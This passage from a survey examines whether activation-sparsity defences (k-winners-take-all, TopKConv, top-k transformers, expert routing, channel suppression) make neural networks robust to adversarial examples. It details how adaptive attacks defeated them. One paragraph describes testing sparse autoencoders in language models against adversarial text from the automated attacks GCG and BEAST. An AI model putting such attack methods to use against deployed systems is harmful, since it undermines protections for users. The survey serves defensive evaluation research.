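On average, between two and three of the four activations survive. With more draws, nearly all of them would survive and the network would behave like the original, while fewer draws would make it less predictable but also less accurate. Dhillon and colleagues mostly tested SAP-100, which makes as many draws as the layer has activations.

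Because the largest activations usually survive and the averages stay the same, the method works on a trained network without retraining. Dropout, an older technique that removes each activation with equal probability, gave little protection in the same tests. So did adding random noise to the weights or activations, scaling them at random, and pruning weights by similar random sampling. Dhillon and colleagues could not explain why only their method worked.

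Their main test used a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The attack moved each pixel value by one step at a time on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Largest change per pixel value | Original network | SAP-100, attacked with its own gradients | SAP-100, attacked with the original network's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
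| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

The last column casts doubt on the defence's apparent gain in accuracy at a budget of 4, from 31.0% to 76.7%. Knowing more about a defence should never make an attack weaker, yet an attacker who ignored the random draw and used the original network's gradients brought accuracy down to 50.8%, far lower than the 76.7% left by an attacker who took the defence into account.

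Dhillon and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to noise. Each run of the network gives a different gradient, and their attack averaged only ten runs at each step. It also took few steps, only four at a budget of 4. This explains why the attack was weak but gives no reason to think the network was robust.

A better attack, which averaged gradients over 1,000 runs, took about six hours for 512 images, because each run took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors. Even then, SAP-100 remained more accurate than the original network against the one-step attack FGSM at perturbation budgets of 1 and 2. Dhillon and colleagues also combined the method with adversarial training, which made little difference against small changes but added almost eight percentage points of accuracy at budgets of 16 and 32.

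They also reported gains outside image classification, in networks that play Atari video games. The defence nearly always raised the score when an attack altered the screen, but without an attack it lowered the score in all six games, by between 4.5% and 65.8%.

Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the defence's randomness and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of about 8 on the same scale. They ran their attacks until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. The budget was twice the largest in the table, so the 0% does not directly contradict the 76.7%. But an ordinary undefended network also scores 0% at that budget, so there is no sign that the randomness helped, and it mostly made the gradient take more computation to estimate.

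### k-winners-take-all

Xiao and colleagues knew that an attacker can average away randomness, so their defence has none. It replaces every ReLU in a network with a function called k-winners-take-all, or k-WTA:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise

Here y is the list of a layer's values before the activation function. If two values tie for the last place among those kept, the layer keeps the one that comes first in the list.

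In a convolutional layer, the function first flattens all the channels into one list of N values. It then keeps the k = ⌊γN⌋ largest, where γ is the share to keep. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values has N = 65,536, so γ = 0.1 keeps 6,553 of them. Because the function selects from all the channels together, one channel may keep most of its values while another loses all of them. Xiao and colleagues found this joint selection more effective than selecting within each channel. They used the same γ in every layer because varying it brought no clear gain.

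A network with a small γ trains slowly because only a small part of it is active for any one image, and different images use different parts. Under ordinary training, Xiao and colleagues therefore began with γ = 0.2 and trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images. They then lowered γ by 0.005 every two epochs until it reached 0.1, which took another 40 epochs. Networks trained this way had higher clean and robust accuracy than networks that started at their final γ.

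### How a small change makes the output jump

Suppose a layer has the four values 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10, and k-WTA keeps two of them. A unit in the next layer multiplies the four outputs by the weights 1, 2, −2 and 1 and adds the results. The attacker now changes the image slightly, and the third value rises by 0.02:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the layer | 0.90, 0.51, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.51, 0.52, 0.10 |
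| Output of k-WTA | 0.90, 0.51, 0, 0 | 0.90, 0, 0.52, 0 |
| Sum in the next layer with k-WTA | 1.92 | −0.14 |
| Sum in the next layer with ReLU | 1.02 | 0.98 |

With ReLU, the sum falls by 0.04. With k-WTA, it falls by 2.06, because the third value has overtaken the second and brought a different weight into play. Nearly all of this drop happens at the instant when the two rivals are equal. If x* is the value they share at that moment, the size of the jump is

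(weight of the new winner − weight of the old winner) · x*

which is (−2 − 2) · 0.51 = −2.04 here. The remaining 0.02 comes from the third value's further rise from 0.51 to 0.52. A smaller γ makes the jumps larger, since the last place then goes to a larger value.

The gradient does not reflect the jump. Before the swap, the third value does not contribute to the sum, so the derivative of the sum with respect to it is zero. An attacker who follows the gradient has no reason to raise that value, even though an increase of just over 0.01 would lower the sum by two. In a deep network, a swap in one layer also changes the inputs to the next, where it can cause more swaps.

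Xiao and colleagues expected this to defeat the usual attack on functions without a usable derivative, which substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The attacker would need an approximation in every layer, and they argued that the errors would quickly add up.

For the defence to work, swaps must be common. The previous section described the opposite case, in which a large gap between winners and losers keeps the selection stable. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer almost any change to the image alters the set of winners. Their theorem considers a layer of l units with random weights and no constant terms, which reads an image x of m numbers. Making the whole image brighter or darker by a constant factor scales every value in the layer equally and leaves the winners unchanged. The theorem therefore uses d, the distance between the original and the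 altered image at right angles to the original, after allowing for such scaling. If

l ≥ C · (m/γβ) · log(m/γβ)

for some constant C, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ every altered image with d²/‖x‖² ≥ β has a different set of winners from x. The wider the layer, the smaller β can be.

The required width is very large for a real image. For a uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image (m = 3,072) and an attack that moves half its values up by 8/255 and the other half down, β is about 0.004. With γ = 0.1, m/γβ is about 7.8 million, while the example layer above has 65,536 units. The theorem doesn't give the value of C, so we can't use it to tell whether such a layer is wide enough. It shows why width favours swaps, but it covers only random weights in a single fully connected layer. The evidence that trained networks swap often enough to disrupt an attack is experimental. When Xiao and colleagues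 plotted the loss around test images, the surface was far more jagged with k-WTA than with ReLU.

The theorem also implies that lowering γ has a drawback. Each jump gets larger, but the required width grows, so the jumps may lie further apart. In the experiments, robust accuracy under PGD rose as γ fell towards 0.1, but both clean and robust accuracy dropped sharply below that.

### Why training still works

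Xiao and colleagues offered a second theorem to explain why the jumps don't also disrupt training, which follows gradients with respect to the weights instead of the image. If a layer with random weights is wide enough and the training images are not too similar in direction, then very likely no two images share any winners. Training can then adjust the weights that matter for one image with almost no effect on another.

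In a network of realistic size, the sets of winners for different images overlap only weakly. A small change to the weights alters the winners for a few images, and the training loss is a sum over many, so the individual jumps barely affect it. Xiao and colleagues recorded a largely smooth loss during training.

The defence therefore depends on the attacker using the gradient at only one point at a time. Training gets a useful gradient from a jagged function by combining many images. An attacker has only one image, but can make thousands of slightly different copies of it and combine their gradients in the same way.

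### The original results

Xiao and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Robust accuracy in this table is the lowest result from several attacks, including PGD with 40 steps, and the k-WTA networks have γ = 0.1:

| Training | ReLU, clean | ReLU, robust | k-WTA, clean | k-WTA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.5% | 43.6% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
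| TRADES | 79.7% | 49.8% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| Free adversarial training, a faster variant | 82.6% | 41.6% | 78.4% | 49.1% |

With PGD adversarial training, k-WTA appeared to raise robust accuracy by 7.1 points and lower clean accuracy by 4.6 points. Its 13.1% robust accuracy after ordinary training was more surprising, since a ReLU network trained that way has no measurable robustness at this budget. With ordinary training on MNIST, the apparent gain was even larger, from 0% to 62.2% at a budget of 0.3. Results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, followed the same pattern.

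Xiao and colleagues checked whether black-box attacks did better than white-box ones, a common sign of gradient masking. They used transfer attacks, which create adversarial examples on one network and try them on another. They considered a copy of the target trained from a different random start to be the strongest source of these examples. An ordinarily trained ReLU network had 4.8% accuracy on examples from its copy. The k-WTA network trained the same way had 71.2% accuracy on examples from its own copy, compared with 13.1% under white-box attack, so this sign seemed to be absent.

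One of their own results suggested the opposite. Examples made on an ordinary ReLU network reduced the k-WTA network's accuracy to 61.2%, ten points lower than examples made on another k-WTA network did, although one would expect a network with the same design to produce more effective examples. Xiao and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples for the two kinds of network tend to be separate, but that does not explain why those from the ReLU network were more effective. A simpler explanation is that PGD produced poor examples on the second k-WTA network because that network's gradients were as unhelpful as those of the network being attacked.

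### The attack that broke it

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the networks that Xiao and colleagues had released, which used γ = 0.1, at a budget of 8/255. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck.

They then measured how the scores changed as they moved an image in a random direction, by at most 0.1% of its range. The gap between the correct class and its nearest rival stayed roughly constant for a short distance, then jumped to a new level, and this pattern repeated. The gradient gives the slope on one of these plateaus but does not capture the jumps between them, which account for most of the change over any useful distance.

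An attacker can detect the jumps by comparing points that are further apart. Suppose the sum in the four-value example is the score for the correct class, which the attacker wants to lower. Its derivative with respect to the third value is zero. But the score is 1.92 when that value is 0.48 and −0.14 when it is 0.52, so the average slope between those points is (−0.14 − 1.92)/0.04 = −51.5, which shows that the attacker can lower the score by raising the third value.

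The final attack applied this idea to whole images. At each step, it made 20,000 noisy copies of the image by adding random perturbations in opposite pairs, and used the copies to estimate an average gradient. The noise had a standard deviation of 8/255, as large as the perturbation budget, so the estimate covered many plateaus. Over its 100 steps, the attack needed two million noisy copies of each image.

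| k-WTA network, γ = 0.1 | Original robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The main error in the original evaluation was to assume that an attack with access to gradients is always stronger than one without, which is false for a defence designed to make gradients useless. Xiao and colleagues did not try attacks that repeatedly query the network and use its scores or labels to decide where to move next. These attacks can detect a jump in the network's output that the gradient doesn't reflect.

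The transfer attacks were a poor substitute. Networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal representations if they start from different random weights, so an example that fools one may not fool another. Tramèr and colleagues observed that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such attacks are therefore unlikely to disprove a claimed robust accuracy of 50% or less, and the two claims here were 13.1% and 50.7%.

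The evaluation also had smaller problems. The gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and were not repeated, although repeating them can often lower robust accuracy by ten points or more. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack looked for changes that were small in Euclidean norm, while the test limited the change to each pixel. Xiao and colleagues also did not plot accuracy against the size of the allowed change, which might have exposed the masking.

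### Why adversarial training became worse

The second row of the table is the stronger evidence against k-WTA, because a ReLU network with the same architecture and adversarial training had 43.6% robust accuracy in the original tests. Replacing ReLU with k-WTA therefore removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training.

Adversarial training can only teach a network to resist the examples that its training attack finds. Xiao and colleagues trained with eight-step PGD, which depends on the gradients that k-WTA disrupts. The training attack therefore missed the most harmful changes to the input, and the network learned to classify weak adversarial examples correctly. PGD failed at test time for the same reason, which made the training look successful. The averaging attack found the harmful changes that PGD had missed.

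Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several other defences they studied, and they recommended using a strong adaptive attack during training as well as in the final test. For k-WTA, that would take a great deal of computation. If each of the eight training steps needed 20,000 noisy copies, one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would involve eight billion copies. An estimate that takes less computation might be good enough for training, but the original experiments did not include one.

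Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the jumps could also create adversarial examples where a smoother network would be confidently correct, because a sudden fluctuation in the scores can put the wrong class ahead. If so, k-WTA would add errors for an attacker to find, as well as hiding existing ones.

These results don't prove that activation sparsity is useless. An ordinary ReLU network also scores 0% at a budget of 8/255, so the first row of the table shows only that k-WTA gives no protection at that budget. It might still help slightly against smaller changes. Tramèr and colleagues said that some versions of the techniques they broke might improve robustness, but that anyone claiming this needs a strong adaptive evaluation to support it.

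### Attacks through an imitation network

The averaging attack requires a lot of computation, and an attacker may not have unlimited access to the network. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested whether k-WTA resists a more limited attacker, who cannot see the weights or the scores but can submit images and read the predicted labels. The attacker trains an imitation of the defended network on those labels, creates adversarial examples using the imitation, and submits them to the real network.

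The imitation was a small convolutional network with ReLU, so its gradients were usable. Neither the k-WTA network nor the undefended one had adversarial training. The strongest attack on the undefended network was the momentum iterative method, a relative of PGD that carries over part of its direction from one step to the next. This table gives accuracy under that attack on CIFAR-10, according to how many of the original training images the attacker had:

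| Share of training images available | Undefended network | k-WTA network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the k-WTA network was 12 to 26 points less accurate under attack than the undefended network once the attacker had at least a quarter of the data. Mahmood and colleagues understated this when they described k-WTA as about the same as no defence or slightly worse. They attributed the difference to the k-WTA network's lower accuracy on unaltered images (87.5% against 92.8%), which they thought was due to the two networks' different software. But that difference of about five points is too small to explain a gap of 24 points under attack.

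When the attacker could not query the defended network and trained the imitation on the original labels instead, the k-WTA network had 38.5% accuracy under the same attack and the undefended network had 38.4%. A plausible reason the queries made such a large difference is that they let the imitation learn the general shape of the k-WTA network's decisions without the jumps, which gave the attacker the smooth gradient that the defence was supposed to hide. This would not explain why the k-WTA network did worse than the undefended one when the attacker could use queries, but extra errors caused by the jumps might.

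On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, k-WTA lowered accuracy from 11.1% to 6.3% when the attacker had all the training images. The difference is smaller, but the undefended network's accuracy was already low.

### Competition in small groups

An older function, local winner-takes-all, divides a layer into small groups and keeps the largest value in each. Its original purpose was to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks when they learn new ones. If the four values from the earlier example form two groups, 0.90 with 0.51 and 0.50 with 0.10, the function keeps 0.90 and 0.50. Raising 0.50 to 0.52 then causes no swap, because 0.51 is in the other group. The same change would cause a swap if 0.51 and 0.50 were grouped together. In a layer with thousands of groups, swaps can still happen in many of them.

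Xiao and colleagues compared the two functions in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, keeping a tenth of the activations in each case:

| Training | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Local winner-takes-all | 82.8% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | Local winner-takes-all | 71.4% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% |

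They concluded that k-WTA was the better defence, and two other architectures gave the same ranking. The clean accuracy figures are reliable, and with adversarial training, local competition scored 12.1 points lower than ReLU. The robustness figures come from the same attacks that badly overestimated k-WTA's robustness, so the ranking may only reflect which function disrupts gradients more.

Later networks made the local competition random. In a stochastic local winner-takes-all layer, each group picks its winner at random, with larger activations more likely to be picked. This combines the two problems that misled the earlier evaluations: the gradient varies from run to run, and the output jumps whenever the winner changes. An attack has to average over both the random draws and the inputs near the image. If it averages over only one, it can fail even when the network isn't robust.

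Popovic and colleagues found that defences based on random noise often get most of their apparent robustness from masked gradients, so standard tests reveal little about how robust a stochastic winner-takes-all network is. A high score should be treated as weak evidence unless the attack was designed for that network and used enough random draws and steps that adding more no longer lowers the score.

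## Top-k convolutions and top-k transformer layers

The k-winners-take-all defence picks one set of winners for a whole layer, and every unit in the next layer receives the same set. Other top-k designs let each unit pick its own inputs, keep the strongest positions within each channel, or limit how many hidden units a transformer may use. Researchers often report that these designs improve robustness, but many mean robustness to random noise or misleading textures. Evidence about deliberate attacks is scarce, and the clearest gains come from networks that also had adversarial training.

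### Dynamic-K

Sun, Ravi and Singh (2019), in *Adaptive Activation Thresholding*, wanted networks whose decisions people could follow. The last layer of an ordinary classifier scores each class by adding up hundreds of weighted features, and the weights can be hard to interpret. In their toy example, a network tells televisions from laptops using three features, and its score for "laptop" is

1.4 × keyboard − 0.2 × screen − 0.2 × remote control

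The negative weight on the screen is odd, since laptops have screens. It arises because training separates the two classes, and televisions have screens too. A person would find 0.5 × keyboard + 0.5 × screen easier to understand.

Dynamic-K encourages weights of this kind by letting each class use at most K features for any one image. If xᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its weight for the class, the score is

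Y = max over r of Σᵢ rᵢwᵢxᵢ, where every rᵢ is 0 or 1 and at most K of them are 1

The layer computes all the products, keeps the K largest and adds them. It never keeps a negative product, because dropping it gives a higher total, so no feature can count against a class. The method doesn't save computation in this layer, since it must compute every product before ranking them.

Sun and colleagues replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18, which reads 512 features, and trained the network on CIFAR-10 and on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene:

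| Features allowed per class | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 (ordinary layer) | 95.10% | 53.69% |
| 1 | 95.02% | 27.83% |
| 5 | 95.12% | 53.60% |
| 25 | 95.04% | 53.87% |
| 100 | 95.12% | 53.81% |

Five features per class were enough even for 365 classes. With K = 5, about 99% of the last layer's weights on Places365 were smaller than 0.001, so selecting features separately for each image also made the weights sparse. This is probably because a weight gets no gradient if the layer never selects its product, while weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, keeps shrinking it. The units feeding the layer also matched recognisable concepts such as "water" more closely when K was small. All these experiments concerned interpretability and accuracy, and none involved an attack.

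### TopKConv

*TopKConv* (Eigen and Sadovnik, 2021) extended the idea to convolutional layers and combined it with Dynamic-K as a defence. Its premise is that attackers exploit features people would not use, and that a network with more parameters than it needs has many such features. Limiting the number of input channels that build each feature map should push the network towards features that people can understand, which should be harder to exploit.

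At each position, a convolutional filter computes one contribution from each input channel and adds them up. Here is the Dynamic-K rule at a single position, with four input channels and k = 2:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.85 | −0.6 | 2.55 |
| Two largest contributions | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| The same, after an attacker raises channel 3 by 0.1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 2.35 |

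Another filter in the same layer has different weights, so it might keep channels 3 and 4.

The attack in the last row changes which channels win, but the output rises by only 0.05. Channels 2 and 3 contribute equally at the moment they swap, so the total doesn't jump. Selecting contributions that already include the weights avoids the jumps of k-winners-take-all and gives the attacker a more useful gradient, which makes a standard attack such as PGD a fairer test.

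The rule also limits how much an attacker can change the sum. If an attack can change each contribution by at most δ, it can change an ordinary sum over C channels by up to Cδ, but a sum of the k largest by only up to kδ. In the example, with δ = 0.1, these limits are 0.4 and 0.2. As with sparse linear classifiers, this helps only if the selection doesn't shrink the correct answer's lead by as much. It may well shrink it that much, since the discarded channels also carry information, such as channel 4's −0.6, which was evidence that the filter's pattern was absent.

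Small changes to the selection rule would make the output jump again. If the layer ranked contributions by absolute size, moving channel 4 from −0.89 to −0.91 would displace channel 2 and drop the output from 2.30 to 0.49. Choosing the channels once for a whole feature map could cause similar jumps, because two channels that tie overall can still differ at a given position. The abstract of *TopKConv* describes the method only as reducing the number of channels used to construct each feature map, which is consistent with any of these rules.

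The abstract reports a significant increase in robust accuracy, with no loss of clean accuracy and no need for adversarial training. It does not state the datasets, attacks, perturbation budget or size of the increase, and does not mention an adaptive attack. The claim deserves little weight without these details, because networks without adversarial training rarely stay accurate under strong attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without robust training to below 10% accuracy. Two of the training setups it examined appeared to improve robustness under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although these differences were not statistically significant.

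Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* that robust networks tend to have more interpretable gradients, but that it was unclear whether making a network interpretable would make it robust. A later method, *Top-GAP*, limits the spatial size of the features a network learns and reports over 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with no loss of clean accuracy. That robustness figure comes from 20-step PGD, and PGD had greatly overestimated the robustness of k-winners-take-all.

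### Shape and texture

People mostly recognise objects by their shape, whereas convolutional networks rely heavily on texture. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses top-k selection to reduce this difference. Its layer keeps the k responses with the largest absolute values in each channel and sets the rest to zero, so every channel stays active, but only at its strongest positions. In the small three-channel layer from the first section, keeping one value per channel would leave 2.1, −0.7 and 1.7.

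They first added this operation to AlexNet and VGG16, two older image classifiers, without retraining them. Each test image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias was the fraction of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Keeping 10% or 20% of the responses gave these networks at least as much shape bias as the best vision transformers in the comparison.

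However, this score can rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They also found that many of the test images were hard to recognise. Networks that could answer with any of their usual labels identified the shape in only 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. Removing 80% or 90% of the responses from an already trained network could easily damage its texture recognition, so the result for AlexNet and VGG16 is weak evidence that the removal improves shape recognition.

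A second experiment avoids the ratio. Li, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, with and without a layer that kept 20% of the responses. They then measured accuracy on the original test images and on versions repainted in the style of unrelated pictures:

| Network | Set 1, original | Set 1, repainted | Set 2, original | Set 2, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
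| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| With top-k selection | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| With top-k selection, each winner replaced by its channel's average winner | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

Top-k selection improved accuracy on the repainted images by 6 to 7 points without lowering it on the originals. The last row shows that the positions of the strong responses carry much of the useful information. Even without the differences in strength between winners in the same channel, the network did at least as well as the ordinary network on repainted images, though worse on the originals.

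None of these images came from an attacker who had studied the network, and Li, Li and colleagues say that they do not mean adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness also can't be inferred from greater shape bias. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) describes the idea that shape bias causes robustness as only a hypothesis, even for unusual images not designed to fool a network, and cites work that found no clear causal link.

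### Top-k Transformers

Most language models and many recent image classifiers are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. Its attention layers pass information between tokens, and small two-layer networks between the attention layers process each token separately.

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) found that the hidden layers of these small networks become very sparse during ordinary training with ReLU. About half the units are active at the start, but after training an average of only 3.0% were active in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B/16, an image classifier. Different units were active for different inputs, and larger models tended to be sparser. Networks trained on random labels or random images also became much sparser, so the structure of natural data can't fully explain the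 effect. The researchers suspected that the training process itself was responsible, and proved that the gradient tends to push active units towards zero at the start of training.

A Top-k Transformer makes this sparsity explicit. For a token x, its two-layer network computes

f(x) = V · Topₖ( ReLU(Kᵀx) )

where K and V are the two weight matrices and Topₖ sets everything except the k largest values to zero. ViT-B/16 has 3,072 hidden units in each of these layers, of which about 190 are normally active, so k = 128 removes about a third of the active units on average. This is a much milder change than keeping a tenth of the values in a layer that would otherwise be dense, and it explains why clean accuracy hardly moves.

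Li, You and colleagues trained an ordinary ViT and a version with k = 128 on ImageNet, without adjusting any other settings:

| Test | Ordinary ViT | Top-128 ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% |
| Unaltered images, after training with 40% random labels | 59.44% | 62.13% |
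| Unaltered images, after training with 80% random labels | 25.35% | 30.80% |

The noise results are averages over five levels of severity. The sparser network was also slightly better calibrated, with the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy falling from 8.42% to 7.48%. These are useful gains for such a simple change, but these tests don't involve an attacker either, because the noise is random and the wrong labels affect training rather than the images given to the finished network.

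### Why noise is a poor substitute for an attack

The effects of random changes to different pixels partly cancel, while an attacker chooses changes that all move the score in the same direction. For a linear classifier with weights w, independent noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel typically moves the score by σ‖w‖₂, while the per-pixel attack described earlier moves it by ε‖w‖₁.

The two linear classifiers from the second section show how far apart these can be. Both have ‖w‖₂ = 1. With σ and ε both set to 8/255:

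| | 1,000 equal weights | 10 equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Typical score change from random noise | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Largest score change from an attack | 0.99 | 0.099 |

The two classifiers would perform the same in a noise test, although an attacker can move one's score ten times as far as the other's. A network may also handle typical noise better while remaining just as vulnerable in some rare direction. The Top-128 ViT's gain of two to three points is therefore weak evidence about its robust accuracy.

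Work on efficient language models uses "robustness" in another sense. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) mostly uses it to mean how well a model keeps working when more of its activations are set to zero. A model that tolerates this well can still be easy to attack.

Efficiency is also the purpose of a later design from Google, which You, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Spark Transformer*. It activates only 8% of the hidden units, limits attention to 256 tokens and needs 2.5 times fewer arithmetic operations than a comparable model, with nearly the same quality. Finding the exact top k requires sorting, which can slow training tenfold on specialised chips, so the model estimates a cutoff θ from the mean and standard deviation of a layer's values:

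θ = mean + standard deviation × Q(1 − share kept)

Here Q gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a chosen share of values falls. Keeping the top 8% of values requires a Q of about 1.4. The layer then subtracts θ from every value and sets negative results to zero. If θ is 1.40, a value of 1.41 becomes 0.01, so a unit's output rises continuously from zero as it crosses the cutoff. This would make adversarial tests that use ordinary gradients more trustworthy than they were for k-winners-take-all, but the reported experiments measure only quality and speed.

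### Attacks on top-k routing and sparse language models

A sparse mixture-of-experts layer applies top-k selection to much larger units. It contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that scores them for each input. Only the k highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by the gate's scores.

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) put such layers into ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks and attacked them on CIFAR-100 with 20-step PGD and AutoPGD. In the main comparison, each layer had four experts and replaced an ordinary block near the end of the network. With ordinary training, the layers raised robust accuracy only modestly. With adversarial training, the best versions clearly outperformed the original networks under both attacks, and their clean accuracy was the same or slightly higher.

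Sparsity is probably not the main reason. Four experts have more weights than the single block they replace, and adversarial training benefits from extra capacity. The sparsest choice, running one expert, also gave lower robust accuracy than running two. A fair test would need a dense network with as many weights. Pavlitska and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse mixtures and dense networks behaved similarly under adversarial training.

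The results for single experts are also evidence against input-dependent selection as the cause. With one of the methods for balancing the experts' workload, the gate sent most images to a few experts, which then received most of the adversarial training. When Pavlitska and colleagues sent every image to one fixed expert, some experts were more robust alone than the complete layer. An attacker may also be able to exploit the gate, since a small change to an image can make the gate send it to a weaker expert. Both attacks in the study follow gradients and can miss such a switch, so a gradient-free attack or one aimed at the gate could lower the scores.

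*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a related form of activation sparsity in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features. The researchers inserted one into a model and tested the result on adversarial text that two automated attacks, GCG and BEAST, had produced using the original model. The text worked less often when the autoencoder kept fewer features active. The protection was much weaker when the autoencoder was inserted in a late layer.

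This dose-response pattern is good evidence that sparsity disrupts attacks designed for another version of the model. It is much weaker evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows about the autoencoder, because the main analysis excluded attacks produced on the same model they targeted. K-winners-take-all had also looked far more robust than it was when tested on transferred examples.

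## Suppressing channels that adversarial inputs activate

Top-k selection mostly selects activations by size, but an attack can make an activation large. Several later defences rate whole channels by how much they support a class, and scale down those that support it weakly or count against it. TopKConv also limits channels, but not according to the class the network is about to predict. The defences in this section are combined with adversarial training. The papers that introduced them report gains of several points over adversarial training alone, but most of these gains disappeared when other researchers ran AutoAttack.

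### What an attack does to the channels

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) compared how natural images and adversarial versions made by 20-step PGD activate the last layer of channels in a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each of the 512 channels over its positions to get one number per channel.

In networks with ordinary training, the averages were generally higher for adversarial images. Adversarial training narrowed this gap, mainly by lowering the averages for adversarial images.

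They then counted how often each channel was active among the images of one class, treating a channel as active if its average exceeded 1% of the largest average in the layer. Natural images of a class activated some channels very often and others rarely. Activity was more even for adversarial images, which activated the rare channels more often and the common ones less. Adversarial training brought the two patterns closer together, but about 150 of the rarely active channels still responded to adversarial images. Results were broadly similar with thresholds of 0.5% and 5%, and with a ResNet-152 tested on 5,900 photographs of dogs from ImageNet.

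Bai and colleagues concluded that adversarial training fixes the excess magnitude but not the uneven use of channels. They called the rarely used channels redundant and assumed that these channels make the network vulnerable. However, a rarely active channel may still be important for the inputs that activate it.

*CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used the last-layer weights of a ResNet-18 to identify which channels support or oppose each class. The layer scores a class by a weighted sum of the channel averages, so a channel with a positive weight supports the class and one with a negative weight opposes it. After ordinary training, natural images mostly activated the supporting channels, while adversarial images amplified the opposing ones. Adversarial training reduced this difference, but many opposing channels remained more active for adversarial images than for natural ones.

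The pattern also differed between classes. An adversarially trained network classified 69.0% of cars correctly under 20-step PGD but only 16.7% of cats. For cars, but not for cats, the most active channels were generally those with the largest weights.

These observations describe successful attacks but don't show that the channels cause the vulnerability. An attack that lowers the correct class's score has to weaken supporting channels or strengthen opposing ones, because the score depends only on those channels. If a defence blocks the channels that attacks currently use, an attacker may be able to use others.

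### Channel-wise Activation Suppressing

The defence that Bai and colleagues proposed, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), adds a small module after one of the network's later layers. The module first averages each channel k over its H × W positions:

f̂ₖ = (1/HW) · Σ fₖ(i, j)

An auxiliary classifier then predicts the class from these averages. It is a single linear layer with a weight Mₖ꜀ for every channel k and class c, and its score for class c is the sum of f̂ₖMₖ꜀ over all channels. The module treats these weights as a measure of how important each channel is to each class, and multiplies the original channels by the weights for one class:

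- in training, f̃ₖ = fₖ · Mₖᵧ, where y is the true class;
- at test time, f̃ₖ = fₖ · Mₖŷ, where ŷ is the class that the auxiliary classifier predicts.

The rest of the network receives f̃ instead of f. Training adjusts the network and the auxiliary classifiers together, on adversarial images x′, to lower the combined loss

L = CE(p(x′), y) + (β/S) · Σ CE(p̂ₛ(x′), y)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, p is the network's final prediction, p̂ₛ is the prediction of the auxiliary classifier in module s, S is the number of modules and β sets how much they count.

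Take the small layer from the first section. After ReLU, its three channels have averages of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose the auxiliary classifier has two classes and the weights below:

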